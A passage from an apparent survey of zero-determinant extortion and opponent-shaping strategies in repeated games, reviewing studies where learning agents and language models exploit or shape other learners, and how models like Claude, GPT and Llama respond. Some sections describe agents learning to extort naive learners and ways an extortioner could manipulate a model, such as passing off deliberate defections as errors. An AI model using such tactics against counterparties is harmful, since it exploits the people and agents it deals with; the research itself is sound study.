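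A zero-determinant strategy can force equal scores if and only if one of these pairs of leads lies within the range of the other. Here 4 and 2 both lie between −3 and 7, so such a strategy exists. By their formulas, X can play (1, 0, 5/7, 0) after a round in state A and (1, 2/5, 1, 0) after a round in state B. These probabilities work only if the states strictly alternate, so X must know the schedule beforehand. No partial strategy would work, because players who make the same move get different payoffs.

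In other alternating games, no fair zero-determinant strategy exists. Suppose that in state A, X leads by 2 when both players make the same move, trails by 11 when it alone cooperates, and trails by 1 when it alone defects. In state B the roles are reversed. Then neither pair of leads lies within the range of the other, and neither move reliably puts X ahead or behind.

But X can still force equal scores by ignoring the previous round and choosing at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. If X cooperates with probability 3/16 in every round in state A, it trails by an average of 7/16 there, whatever Y does. Cooperating with probability 13/16 in state B gives X a lead of 7/16, which cancels the deficit from state A.

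### Can X infer what Y wants?

If X doesn't know Y's objective, it might try to infer it from Y's moves. If Y cooperates fully against the factor-3 extortioner, w is probably below one third. Defection is harder to interpret, because Y may be spiteful, a no-regret learner, a selfish player holding out for better terms, or a slow learner that hasn't yet discovered that cooperation raises its payoff.

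X could learn more by trying several extortion factors. If Y cooperates at a factor of 2 but not at 4, w should lie between 1/4 and 1/2. Each trial has to last long enough for Y to adjust, and X gets a payoff of only about 1 per round while Y refuses to cooperate.

If Y realises that X is estimating w from Y's responses, Y can mislead X. Suppose Y is selfish (w = 0) but defects whenever X demands a factor above 1.1. X would conclude that w was about 0.9 and settle for 1.1, which would give Y 2.89 a round. If Y had instead cooperated at a factor of 3, as its true objective favours, X would have had no reason to lower the factor, and Y would have got 1.91 a round.

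*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that inference can fail even when X knows its own payoffs and knows that Y's payoffs are one of two given tables. The benchmark is again X's Stackelberg value, its payoff from the best public commitment. In the paper's construction, for every algorithm X might use, there is a no-regret learner against which X falls short of this value in one of the two games. The total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round doesn't shrink toward zero with longer play.

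X is in a much better position when the payoffs are known. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* shows that if Y always chooses the action with the best payoff so far, X can fix all its moves before the game starts and come as close as it likes to the most that any such plan can guarantee.

The negative result is a worst case, in which the learner can be chosen in response to X's algorithm. The paper presents it as a reason to assume more about the learner than that it has no regret. The payoffs are so hard to recover because a learner can behave in many different ways and still have no regret. A buyer that knew which learning method its supplier's agent used might do considerably better, but an outsider will seldom know how another company trained its agent.

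### Equal scores on different scales

Even with perfect inference, X cannot learn from Y's choices how many of X's points one of Y's points is worth. From the outcomes Y prefers and the gambles it accepts, X can learn how Y ranks outcomes and how large the differences between them are relative to one another. But Y would make the same choices if all its payoffs were three times as large, or 10 points higher.

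The scale of the payoffs doesn't affect an equalizer, since a fixed score is fixed on every scale, but it matters a great deal for the other relations between the players' scores. Suppose each of X's points is worth €1 and each of Y's is worth €3. Tit-for-tat makes the points equal, so Y earns three times as much money as X. The factor-3 extortioner gives X three points for every point Y gains, so both gain the same amount in euros.

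X can't solve the problem by rewriting the table in euros and forcing equal incomes. If Y always defects, it earns at least €3 in every round and X earns at most €1, so no strategy can make their incomes equal. X can equalise their gains over mutual defection, but someone has to decide that mutual defection is the right baseline. If the players would otherwise have traded with somebody else, what they would have earned from that trade may be a better one.

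One could instead rescale each player's payoffs separately so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation is worth 1. The extortion factor then no longer depends on the original units. On this scale, the extortioner in the example still gains three times as much as Y, although their gains in euros are equal. Choosing this scale means deciding that mutual cooperation benefits both players equally, which is a judgement about fairness.

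The choice of zero can make a ratio of scores meaningless. Liu and colleagues describe a strategy that keeps X's score above five times Y's, and call it formally more powerful than ordinary extortion. In their example, mutual defection has a payoff of −1 and the hidden costs are 0.01 and 4. A coin flip sets X's own inner value in every round, so X often incurs the larger cost. If Y always defects and always favours defection, Y scores −0.60 and X scores −3.00. X's score is then five times Y's, which means that X loses five times as much.

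## Can a learning system find such a strategy by itself?

A learning system can find such a strategy by itself in small games. McAvoy and colleagues gave a neural network a payoff relation to enforce, and it found the strategy by playing. Other researchers trained agents only to raise their own scores while their opponents were learning, and several of these agents learned strategies close to extortion. The network's strategy restricts every opponent, whereas the other agents' results depend on meeting opponents like those they trained with.

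### Games with a changing state

A stochastic game is a repeated game with a state that can change from round to round, sometimes because of the players' moves. The alternating games in the last section are simple examples. McAvoy and colleagues give a condition that lets X force a linear relation in any two-player game of this kind. It extends next-round correction: X now attaches its potentials to combinations of a state and a move, not to moves alone. An X that sees the state enforces the relation if, in every state and for every pair of moves,

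deviation = potential of the current state and move − δ × expected potential of the next state and move − (1 − δ) × expected potential of the opening state and move

As before, the potentials cancel in the discounted sum over rounds. The full theorem also covers the case where X sees only part of the state. In that case, the two sides need to match only on average over what X might see and do.

In one of the paper's examples, X is blue, Y is red, and a coin appears in each round, alternating between blue and red. Whoever picks up the coin gains 1 point, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. A player cooperates by leaving the other player's coins alone. If both reach for a coin, each gets it half the time.

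When the coin is blue, X always reaches for it, so only Y's move matters. X leads by 1 point if Y cooperates and trails by an average of 1 if Y defects. When the coin is red, only X's move matters, and X trails by 1 if it cooperates and leads by 1 if it defects. In an endless game, X can therefore force equal scores by copying Y's move at each blue coin when the next red coin appears. The potentials are 0 at a blue coin, −1 for cooperating at a red coin and +1 for defecting there. If Y defects at a blue coin, the deviation is −1, which equals 0 minus the potential of X's defection at the next red coin. X regains the point with that defection.

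Potentials can also carry a correction across many rounds. Suppose each round of the prisoner's dilemma is followed by several empty rounds, in which both players score 0 whatever they do. A memory-one X sees only the previous round, but it can preserve Y's move until the next prisoner's dilemma round by copying it in the first empty round and then repeating its own move. With the standard payoffs, a potential of −5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, in every state, satisfies the condition for equal scores in an endless game.

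### Learning the strategy from play

McAvoy and colleagues don't solve for the strategy. They train one neural network to produce X's probabilities and another to produce the potentials:

1. Choose a relation, such as equal scores, and start both networks at random.
2. Draw an opponent with a random memory-one strategy, and a game length that fits the discount factor.
3. After each round, calculate the deviation from both players' payoffs.
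4. Work out the right-hand side of the condition from the networks' current outputs. The gap between the two sides is the error.
5. Adjust both networks slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
6. When the game ends, bring in a new opponent and keep the networks.

This procedure doesn't reward X for scoring well. The opponents don't have to learn or play sensibly, because they only need to produce a variety of situations.

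The enforcer needs Y's payoff in every round to compute the deviation. Wrong payoffs therefore cause errors, just as they do for an X that calculates its strategy.

The first test used the standard payoffs, a discount factor of 0.99 and equal scores as the target. X played 100 random opponents for about 100 rounds each, making roughly 10,000 small adjustments along the way. Before training, the scores that opponents could reach against X filled a broad region, and a selfish opponent could exploit X. After training, the region had shrunk almost to a line from 1 point each to 3 points each, much as it does under tit-for-tat. An exact line was impossible because equal scores can be guaranteed only in an endless game. The coin game gave a similar result.

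Memory-one opponents are enough to draw this map, because McAvoy and colleagues extend Press and Dyson's result about longer memories to games with several states. But the map is practical only in small games, because the number of strategies grows quickly. Counting the opening move, the prisoner's dilemma has 32 memory-one strategies that never randomise, while a game that alternates between two states has 1,024.

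### When no exact strategy exists

The next game has three moves. A player who cooperates mildly loses 1 point and gives the other player 3, and one who cooperates fully loses 2.5 and gives the other player 4.

| | Y cooperates mildly | Y cooperates fully | Y defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates mildly** | 2, 2 | 3, 0.5 | −1, 3 |
| **X cooperates fully** | 0.5, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | −2.5, 4 |
| **X defects** | 3, −1 | 4, −2.5 | 0, 0 |

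Full cooperation is more generous than mild cooperation but wasteful, so the players' combined score is highest when both cooperate mildly. When the enforcer, X, aimed for equal scores, the region again shrank almost to a line, with mild cooperation by both players at the top. X had steered a selfish Y towards the efficient outcome, though nobody had specified which outcome was efficient.

McAvoy and colleagues then set a generous target, 2 − s_X = 2(2 − s_Y), which no strategy can enforce. As the table shows, if Y always cooperates fully, the deviation (X's payoff − 2 × Y's payoff + 2) is 4, 0.5 or 11, depending on X's move. All three values are positive, so the deviation can never average zero.

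The enforcer trained on this impossible target, so its error could not reach zero, and the reachable scores still filled a two-dimensional region. But Y again scored highest in that region when both players cooperated mildly, so a selfish Y that found its best reply would produce the outcome X wanted.

On a line with equal scores, any change that helps Y helps X by the same amount, whereas in a region Y can gain for a while as X's score falls. McAvoy and colleagues show the same contrast in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 0 and −2. A selfish learner eventually cooperates with both Pavlov and tit-for-tat, but against Pavlov it can take a long time, and X's score may fall before it rises. X therefore has reason to prefer the line if it doesn't know when Y will stop learning.

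In the last experiment, X trained against an opponent that was also learning. Y used policy gradients to raise its own score, and empty rounds separated the rounds that counted. Over 100 runs, both players' average scores rose slowly. Some pairs soon reached mutual cooperation, while others improved little or did worse. McAvoy and colleagues mapped the scores the players could reach in a successful run and an unsuccessful one. In both, Y could have raised its score only by raising X's too. They conclude that the unsuccessful run failed because Y did not learn to raise its score, so X did not benefit from having linked the two scores.

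### Shaping an opponent's learning

In all these experiments, a person chose the relation. To find extortion by itself, an agent has to learn that extortion raises its score, which it can't do if it treats its opponent as fixed. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) had two such naive learners play each other, and both learned to defect. Their alternative, LOLA, started the field of opponent shaping. A LOLA agent assumes that Y is about to take one small step towards a higher score, and changes its own strategy partly to influence that step.

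Suppose, with the standard payoffs, that both players cooperate at random half the time. If Y cooperated more often, X's score would rise at a rate of 3.5 points per unit of probability, but Y's own score would fall at a rate of 1.5, so Y's next step will be to cooperate less. X can change this by making its own cooperation depend on Y's last move. In the table, Y's step is 0.1 times the slope of its score.

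| X's chance of cooperating | Direct effect on X's score | Effect on Y's slope | Total effect in LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Y cooperated | −0.75 | +3 | −0.75 + 0.1 × 3.5 × 3 = +0.30 |
| After Y defected | −0.75 | −4 | −0.75 − 0.1 × 3.5 × 4 = −2.15 |

A naive learner would lower X's probability of cooperating by the same amount whether the other player had just cooperated or defected. LOLA raises the probability after cooperation and lowers it after defection, which moves X towards tit-for-tat. Two LOLA agents trained together with exact gradients learned tit-for-tat.

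To calculate the added term, X needs Y's payoffs, Y's current strategy and Y's learning rule. Foerster and colleagues also built a version that estimates Y's strategy from Y's moves, but it still assumes the learning rule. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is wrong whenever Y is not a naive learner, such as when Y is another LOLA agent.

### Whole episodes as moves

LOLA accounts for only one step of Y's learning. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which accounts for the whole learning process. Y updates its strategy after each episode of play. M-FOS chooses a complete strategy before each episode and learns by trial and error which sequences of strategies earn the highest total reward over 100 episodes, so it needs no formula for Y's learning rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, it receives Y's current probabilities as input.

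The payoffs in these experiments are equivalent to T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and the table gives scores on that scale.

| X and Y | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| LOLA and a naive learner | 1.70 | 1.48 |
| M-FOS and a naive learner | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | 2.27 | 0.91 |

The naive learner, Y, scores less against M-FOS than the 1 point it could secure by always defecting. No extortionate zero-determinant strategy can push an opponent below that score in this game. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until Y has learned to cooperate, then alternates between defecting and an extortion-like strategy. Y adjusts its play in small steps, so it always lags behind these changes.

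The result against LOLA depends on how Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS. They used a genetic algorithm and a form of policy gradient, and reported the better score for each pairing. The genetic algorithm found the exploitative strategy, while the policy gradient method ended close to mutual cooperation, with 1.97 for M-FOS and 1.98 for LOLA.

To remove the lag, Lu and colleagues gave M-FOS an opponent that sees X's next strategy in advance and computes its best reply. M-FOS then scored 2.29, and the scores that opponents could reach against its strategy lay close to a straight line that favoured X. An exact extortioner would need a factor of about 3 to score that much against a fully cooperative opponent. M-FOS only had to maximise its own score against the best-replying opponent; its objective did not require a linear relation or extortion.

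Other shaping methods give similar results. *Meta-Value Learning* (2023) describes an agent that first uses zero-determinant extortion to get a naive learner to cooperate, then varies its play to exploit the learner further. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) introduces SHAPER, a single network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next. In a coin game played on a grid, SHAPER learned to cooperate about 25 per cent of the time after it had defected and the other player had cooperated, which is close to the factor-3 extortioner's rate of 7/26, or 27 per cent. In both cases, these occasional rewards keep the other player cooperating.

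### A learning rule that produces the effect

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the learning rule itself. In their system, DUOS, a small network takes X's record of each 20-round match as input and changes X's probabilities for the next one. They trained this network against copies of itself, naive learners, fixed strategies and opponents built to exploit it. In use, DUOS has access only to its own payoffs and strategy and both players' moves.

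Over 50 matches with the standard payoffs, DUOS averaged 3.96 points a round against a naive learner, which averaged 0.90. By the last match, the learner was cooperating in 93 per cent of rounds and DUOS in about 16 per cent. DUOS averaged 4.39 points a round in that match, slightly above the limit of 13/3 (about 4.33) for an extortioner in the endless game.

Lee and colleagues tested whether DUOS's final strategy could do this alone by restarting the same learners against that strategy, held fixed from the first match. The learners ended up cooperating in only 14 per cent of rounds, and DUOS scored 1.37 in the last match. The gains therefore came from the way DUOS changed its strategy over time, whereas a zero-determinant strategy has its effect without changing.

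DUOS worked less well in the grid version of the coin game, where the trained rule was practically identical to an ordinary policy gradient and so no longer shaped the opponent.

### When both sides shape

Two fixed extortioners end up defecting against each other. If both keep learning, however, each can raise its own score by cooperating more, because its opponent rewards cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) first trained agents to shape naive learners, and the agents became extortionate. When two of these agents then trained against each other, both became cooperative.

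Agents that started out training only with other shapers never escaped mutual defection, whereas agents that trained with a mixture of naive learners and shapers learned to cooperate. In the mixture, the naive learners make extortion more profitable than defection, and the other shapers make cooperation more profitable than extortion.

Meulemans and colleagues use this to explain why LOLA agents cooperate with each other. A LOLA agent simulates its opponent taking naive learning steps from the opponent's current strategy. After only a few steps, the simulated opponent still resembles another LOLA agent, so the agent prepares for both naive learners and LOLA agents at once. If the agent simulates many steps, the opponent becomes a plain naive learner in the simulation. Both agents then try to extort each other, and both score badly.

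Meulemans and colleagues also developed a training method that doesn't need access to Y's strategy or learning rule. X's network reads the history of several episodes and must infer how Y is learning. Learners usually update from a batch of games played in parallel, so one move by X barely affects the update, but the update then affects every game in the batch. The method adds up these small effects. When the same network was trained with the M-FOS rule, which gives these effects too little weight, the whole group fell back into defection.

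They also tested the method in a more complex game, in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river. The trained agents left most of the cleaning to naive learners but shared it more fairly with one another. The naive learners still earned more with these agents than with agents trained by the older methods.

Lee and colleagues could only partly replicate the results of mixed training. No code was available, so they rebuilt the method themselves. They reproduced the extortion of naive learners but not the cooperation that mixed training is supposed to produce. They also left two other shaping methods out of their comparison because they could not reproduce the published results well enough.

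### Agents that adapt without retraining

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found a simpler route to the same result. Their agents adapt in context, meaning the network's weights stay fixed during a game but its behaviour changes as the history grows. Each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against random memory-one strategies, without being given the opponent's type. The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two training methods.

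Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages:

1. An agent that trained only against random memory-one strategies learned to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and play the best reply.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, exploiting the frozen agent's habit of adapting within the game.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other, and both moved towards cooperation.

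An agent can therefore be vulnerable to extortion even if nobody retrains it. This vulnerability also seems necessary for cooperation. When Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start whom they were facing, or removed the random strategies from training, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

The last stage was less reliable with one of the two training methods, the standard advantage actor-critic. Pairs trained this way began to cooperate, but some later collapsed into defection, depending on the random starting point. Weis and colleagues suggest that the approach would scale to much larger models, but this is still a conjecture because the networks were small and played only the prisoner's dilemma.

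In Lee and colleagues' tournament, shapers from different sources played each other. The table gives scores per round with the standard payoffs. This version of LOLA estimates its opponent's strategy from the opponent's moves, and M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners.

| Players | First player's score | Second player's score |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and a naive learner | 3.88 | 1.08 |
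| M-FOS and SHAPER | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| DUOS and M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| DUOS and DUOS | 2.93 | 2.93 |

Most of these pairs do little better than mutual defection, but DUOS, which trained against copies of itself, cooperates with them almost fully. This kind of training makes a similar difference to M-FOS. Against its own copies, the version in the table scored close to the lowest of any agent, while a version whose training opponents gradually changed from naive learners to other M-FOS agents scored 2.99.

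Failure does more harm in the game of chicken, where two players crash if neither gives way. In the tournament's version, each player gets 3 if both give way and 0 if they crash. When M-FOS played SHAPER, M-FOS averaged 0.06 and SHAPER averaged 0.26. Each had learned from playing naive opponents that refusing to give way earns a higher score.

### What each method needs and what it guarantees

| X's method | What X must know about Y during play | What X can guarantee | Opponents it works against |
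|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated zero-determinant strategy | Moves (and payoffs beforehand) | An exact relation, where one exists | All |
| Enforcer of McAvoy and colleagues | Moves (and payoffs during training) | An approximate relation, if training succeeds | All |
| LOLA | Payoffs, strategy or an estimate of it, learning rule | Nothing | Learners close to the assumed kind |
| M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma | Current strategy | Nothing | Learners like those in training |
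| Learning-aware and in-context agents, DUOS | Moves | Nothing | Learners like those in training |

Unlike zero-determinant players, shapers try to influence where play ends up, and the relation between the scores can change during play. This lets them take more from a naive learner than any extortionate strategy could, but they cannot change the strategy of an opponent that doesn't adapt. A shaper can get at most 1 point a round against an opponent that always defects.

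The last row understates what shaping requires. DUOS doesn't need to know Y's payoffs during play because its developers trained it against simulated opponents with assumed payoffs and learning rules. Some of what it learned carries over to other opponents. In the tournament, it exploited a naive learner that took larger steps than any it had trained against. But none of these experiments tested an opponent whose objective penalizes high payoffs for X, or one whose developers change its objective halfway through. And in the prisoner's dilemma, shaping fails against no-regret learners, as every other method does.

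Shaping may also be harder to recognise than extortion. In the tests described earlier, DUOS's final strategy against the naive learner would look like the strategy of a player who mostly defects. An observer would have to follow how DUOS's strategy changed from match to match to see how it had brought the learner to cooperate.

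## How do language-model agents behave in these games?

Most AI agents now run on language models, whose training text includes much of the literature on the prisoner's dilemma. In experiments, these models usually cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors, but adding a single sentence to the prompt can make a forgiving model always defect. Researchers have also trained one small language model to exploit another. No one appears to have published an experiment testing how a language model responds to an extortioner, or whether it can carry out an extortionate zero-determinant strategy.

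### The strategies of five models

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) measured memory-one strategies directly in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. They described the standard game in neutral words, with moves called L and R. They then told the model what both players had done in the previous round and asked for its next move, repeating each question 50 times. The table gives the share of answers in which the model cooperated.

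| Model | First round | Both cooperated | Only the model cooperated | Only the other player cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The newest of these models, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and developers have since released more capable ones.

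With the standard payoffs, a player that always cooperates after mutual cooperation has a zero-determinant strategy only if p₂ + p₃ = 1 + p₄/2. The two sides are 1.24 and 1.28 for Llama, and they differ by at least 0.5 for each of the other models. Llama's cooperation probabilities are close to (1, 7/26, 1, 7/13), the generous strategy with a factor of 8. With only 50 answers per question, they are also consistent with a generous strategy with any factor above about 4, and with an equalizer that holds Y's score at 3.

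This match is probably a coincidence, and it disappears when the prompt changes. When Pal and colleagues added to the prompt that the game would end with probability 0.01 after each round, Llama stopped cooperating after any defection. When they showed it two previous rounds instead of one, it cooperated after every mutual defection. Llama therefore doesn't keep to the same four probabilities, as an enforcer must, when the description of the game changes.

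An enforcer must also randomise correctly. In 18 of the 25 cases in the table, the model gave the same answer all 50 times. Pal and colleagues chose settings that make the output nearly deterministic, so their data do not show whether a model could cooperate with a chosen probability such as 11/13.

An agent can avoid this problem by writing a program to play for it. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) asked GPT-4o for complete strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, then had it rewrite them in Python. They used 25 strategies for each combination of attitude and prompt style, and each match lasted 1,000 rounds. With the simplest prompt, aggressive programs averaged 2.09 points when they played cooperative ones, and their opponents averaged 1.55. The aggressive programs' gain over mutual defection was therefore about twice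 their opponents', as under extortion by a factor of 2. But these are averages over many pairs of programs, so they do not show that any program forced this ratio on every opponent. When GPT-4o first criticised and revised its strategies, the scores were almost equal, at 2.57 and 2.53. In both cases, the aggressive programs earned less than the roughly 3 points that cooperative programs earned with each other.

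Pal and colleagues also told the models to "exploit the other agent as much as possible". All five then defected after every possible outcome. Constant defection exploits only an opponent that cooperates without getting anything in return. Against a selfish learner, extortion can earn far more than constant defection because it sometimes rewards cooperation. The prompt asked for a single letter with no explanation, but GPT-5 ran at its highest reasoning setting and still chose constant defection.

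### What an extortioner could expect

The next table shows estimated long-run scores for the models against the factor-3 extortioner (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), calculated from the frequencies that Pal and colleagues measured. The extortioner's score comes first. The model's instructions differ by one sentence between columns.

| Model | No added sentence | "Maximize your own number of points" | "Think about fair outcomes" |
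|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.91, 1.64 | 1, 1 | 2.91, 1.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.90, 1.30 | 1, 1 | 3.69, 1.90 |
| GPT-4o | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2.95, 1.65 |
| GPT-5 | 2.76, 1.59 | 2.49, 1.50 | 2.92, 1.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.83, 1.61 | 1, 1 | 2.90, 1.63 |

Without an added sentence in the prompt, none of the five models always cooperates with an extortioner, which would give the extortioner a score of 3.73 and the model 1.91. Four of the five never cooperate in the round after the other player exploits them, and an extortioner regularly exploits a cooperator.

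When told to maximize their own points, four of the five models score less, and the fifth, GPT-4o, already scores the minimum without that instruction. Models had already been told in the original prompt that their final reward was their total points, so the instruction added no information about the payoffs, but it changed Claude from a forgiving player into one that always defects. Asking for fair outcomes makes most of the models more forgiving, which raises their scores but raises the extortioner's three times as much. The most unequal result in the table is Gemini's when told to think about fairness.

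X therefore cannot assume that a model will give in just because its developers told it to maximize profit. However, these calculations treat each model as a fixed rule that uses only one round. A model with access to the whole game might detect that cooperating more would raise its payoff, or it might stop cooperating.

### How models respond over a whole match

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran language models in seven tournaments, most of them against ten classic strategies, and collected 31,949 decisions with a written reason for each. The models were small or old even then: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. The prompt gave them the standard payoffs, up to 20 previous moves, the chance that the match would end after each round, and the goal of maximizing total score.

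| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

When each round has a 75 per cent chance of being the last, a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average, which is too short for any equalizer or extortionate strategy to exist. Defection is then the sensible choice, and Gemini switched to it almost completely, while GPT-4o mini, which had the same stated goal, became more cooperative. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so it is hard to say how reliably one model would outlast another, but the difference in cooperation is too large to be due to chance in a single match.

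The models also differed in how often they cooperated with an opponent that had just exploited them. When the game had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in the next round 3 per cent of the time and GPT-4o mini 16 per cent. In a tournament made up mostly of language models, Claude 3 Haiku did so 63 per cent of the time, so an extortioner would gain most from a model like it.

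Older models could be much less forgiving. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 refused to cooperate again after the other player defected once. According to Pal and colleagues, who review this work, GPT-4 was willing to cooperate again when the prompt warned that the other player might make mistakes. An extortioner might exploit this by describing its deliberate defections as errors.

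### Have models played against extortioners?

The Microsoft study *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) has the largest field of opponents. Its tournament included language models and 240 classical strategies, and used the standard payoffs. Each pair played 20 matches, which either lasted 50 rounds or ended with probability 0.05 after each round. The researchers report that the models did as well as the best classical strategies, or better.

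The published results do not list the 240 strategies, but the names that appear, such as "First by Grofman", match those in the Axelrod library, an open-source collection that includes several extortioners. The models probably played against some of these, but the results include no score against any zero-determinant strategy.

The study is weak evidence on adaptation too. It does not name its models, and it contradicts itself on whether they adjust to a change of opponent faster or more slowly than people. In its table, the models take 3.7 rounds to adjust and the ten human participants take 5.4. The same table reports an average payoff of 4.25 for a model that cooperated 81.4 per cent of the time. That is impossible if the payoff is per round, because a player that cooperates this often can average at most 3.37.

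Of the ten classic strategies that Payne and Alloui-Cros name, only tit-for-tat and a version of it that opens by defecting are zero-determinant. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses fixed opponents that never randomise, so under the standard payoffs none of them can be an equalizer or an extortioner. Wang and colleagues had students play 500 rounds against an extortioner, but nobody appears to have given language models the same test.

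### One language model shaping another

The evidence on opponent shaping is more direct. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted M-FOS and related methods to language models. Two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, played 20-round games with payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

Y adjusted its weights after each game to raise its own payoff. X adjusted its weights only after five games, and it saw a running count of the four outcomes, which carried over from game to game. X could therefore learn how its play in one game affected Y's behaviour in the next.

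Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, scoring 1 point a round each. The shaper scored 3.96, above the maximum of about 3.67 for an extortionate strategy in this game, and left its opponent with 0.10. It first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep its opponent cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. The results were similar for learners that began by cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time.

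How X uses this influence depends on its own objective. In another experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised X's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left everything else unchanged. Every run then ended in mutual cooperation, and Y scored 2.86.

This kind of shaping works only if Y's weights change in response to the games. A deployed language model usually keeps the same weights while it bargains, so the danger arises mainly when its developers retrain it on records of past dealings. The small networks of Weis and colleagues could be extorted without retraining, but no one has tested whether language models can be too.

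### Stakes, language and identity

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that Mistral Large defected more often when every payoff was multiplied by a larger number, though this scaling should make no difference to a player that wants as many points as possible. It also found that models that did well with English prompts tended to do badly with Vietnamese ones, and vice versa.

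Buscemi, Le, Han and colleagues (2026) studied stakes and language together, and trained classifiers to recognise standard strategies in the models' play. *More at Stake* (2026), the first version of that work, reports that the choice of language sometimes mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Such classifiers can assign only the labels they were trained on. The one in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* was trained on four (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and Pavlov), so it would have to label an extortioner as one of these.

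Pal and colleagues found no consistent response across models when they changed the payoffs relative to each other, although such changes should affect behaviour. They set T = 10 + x, R = 10, P = x and S = 0, so a player gave up x points in each round by cooperating. As x rose from 1 to 9, Claude's strategy did not change. GPT-5's chance of cooperating after mutual defection fell from 0.98 to 0.48. Llama's chance of cooperating after being exploited moved between 0.10 and 0.86 with no steady trend. Llama had cooperated in all 50 trials of a one-round game, where cooperating can only lower its score.

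A model's beliefs about its opponent can also affect how much it cooperates. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, presented in 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. Models cooperate more when they believe they are playing a copy of themselves, but the paper found that identity is not the cause, because they cooperate just as much with a stranger whose choices are likely to match their own. If an enforcer could persuade a model that the two of them reason alike, it might therefore gain cooperation that the payoffs alone would not produce.

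The same instruction to be "rational" changed different models' behaviour in opposite directions. After observing a model in 5 to 10 scenarios, Za and colleagues' method could still explain about half of the variation in its behaviour in new ones, and 70 per cent in the best case. An enforcer using this method would do better than guessing, but would still have a large chance of misjudging whether a particular model will cooperate.

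### Would a model recognise extortion?

In the written reasons that Payne and Alloui-Cros collected, models often took their opponents into account. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, which had both played in the tournaments, coded a sample of about 3,200 of these reasons. Where the coders agreed, about three quarters of the reasons from both the Gemini and the OpenAI models did so, and some named a strategy such as tit-for-tat. But one coder counted any reaction to past moves, while the other required a guess about the kind of player, so the true share of reasons that identify a strategy is probably lower.

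Extortion is harder to identify than tit-for-tat because it shows up only in how often a player cooperates after each outcome. Willis and colleagues note that models choosing one move at a time can fail to notice even an opponent that copies them. The programs GPT-4o wrote often included code to detect simple repeating patterns, but an extortioner's random moves contain no such pattern. If it suspected extortion, an agent that can run code could easily estimate the extortioner's probabilities from a long record of play.

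*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that showing models more of a game's history can make them less willing to cooperate, although Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B kept cooperating. The history an agent needs to detect an extortioner could therefore make it less cooperative with honest partners.

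## Does the strategy spread when agents copy what scores well?

Extortion rarely spreads in a large population whose members copy whatever scores well. An extortioner never scores less than its opponent over a long game, but as extortion spreads, extortioners meet each other more often, and when they do, both get only the mutual-defection payoff. Extortion does better among a few players, when two separate populations play each other, and when extortioners can recognise each other and avoid extorting each other.

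The title of Press and Dyson's paper refers to strategies that "dominate any evolutionary opponent", by which they mean a single adapting player, not a population. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013) point out in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* that Press and Dyson also use "dominate" in an unusual sense, to mean that an extortioner earns more than the player it is facing. In game theory, the word usually means that one strategy earns at least as much as another against every possible opponent.

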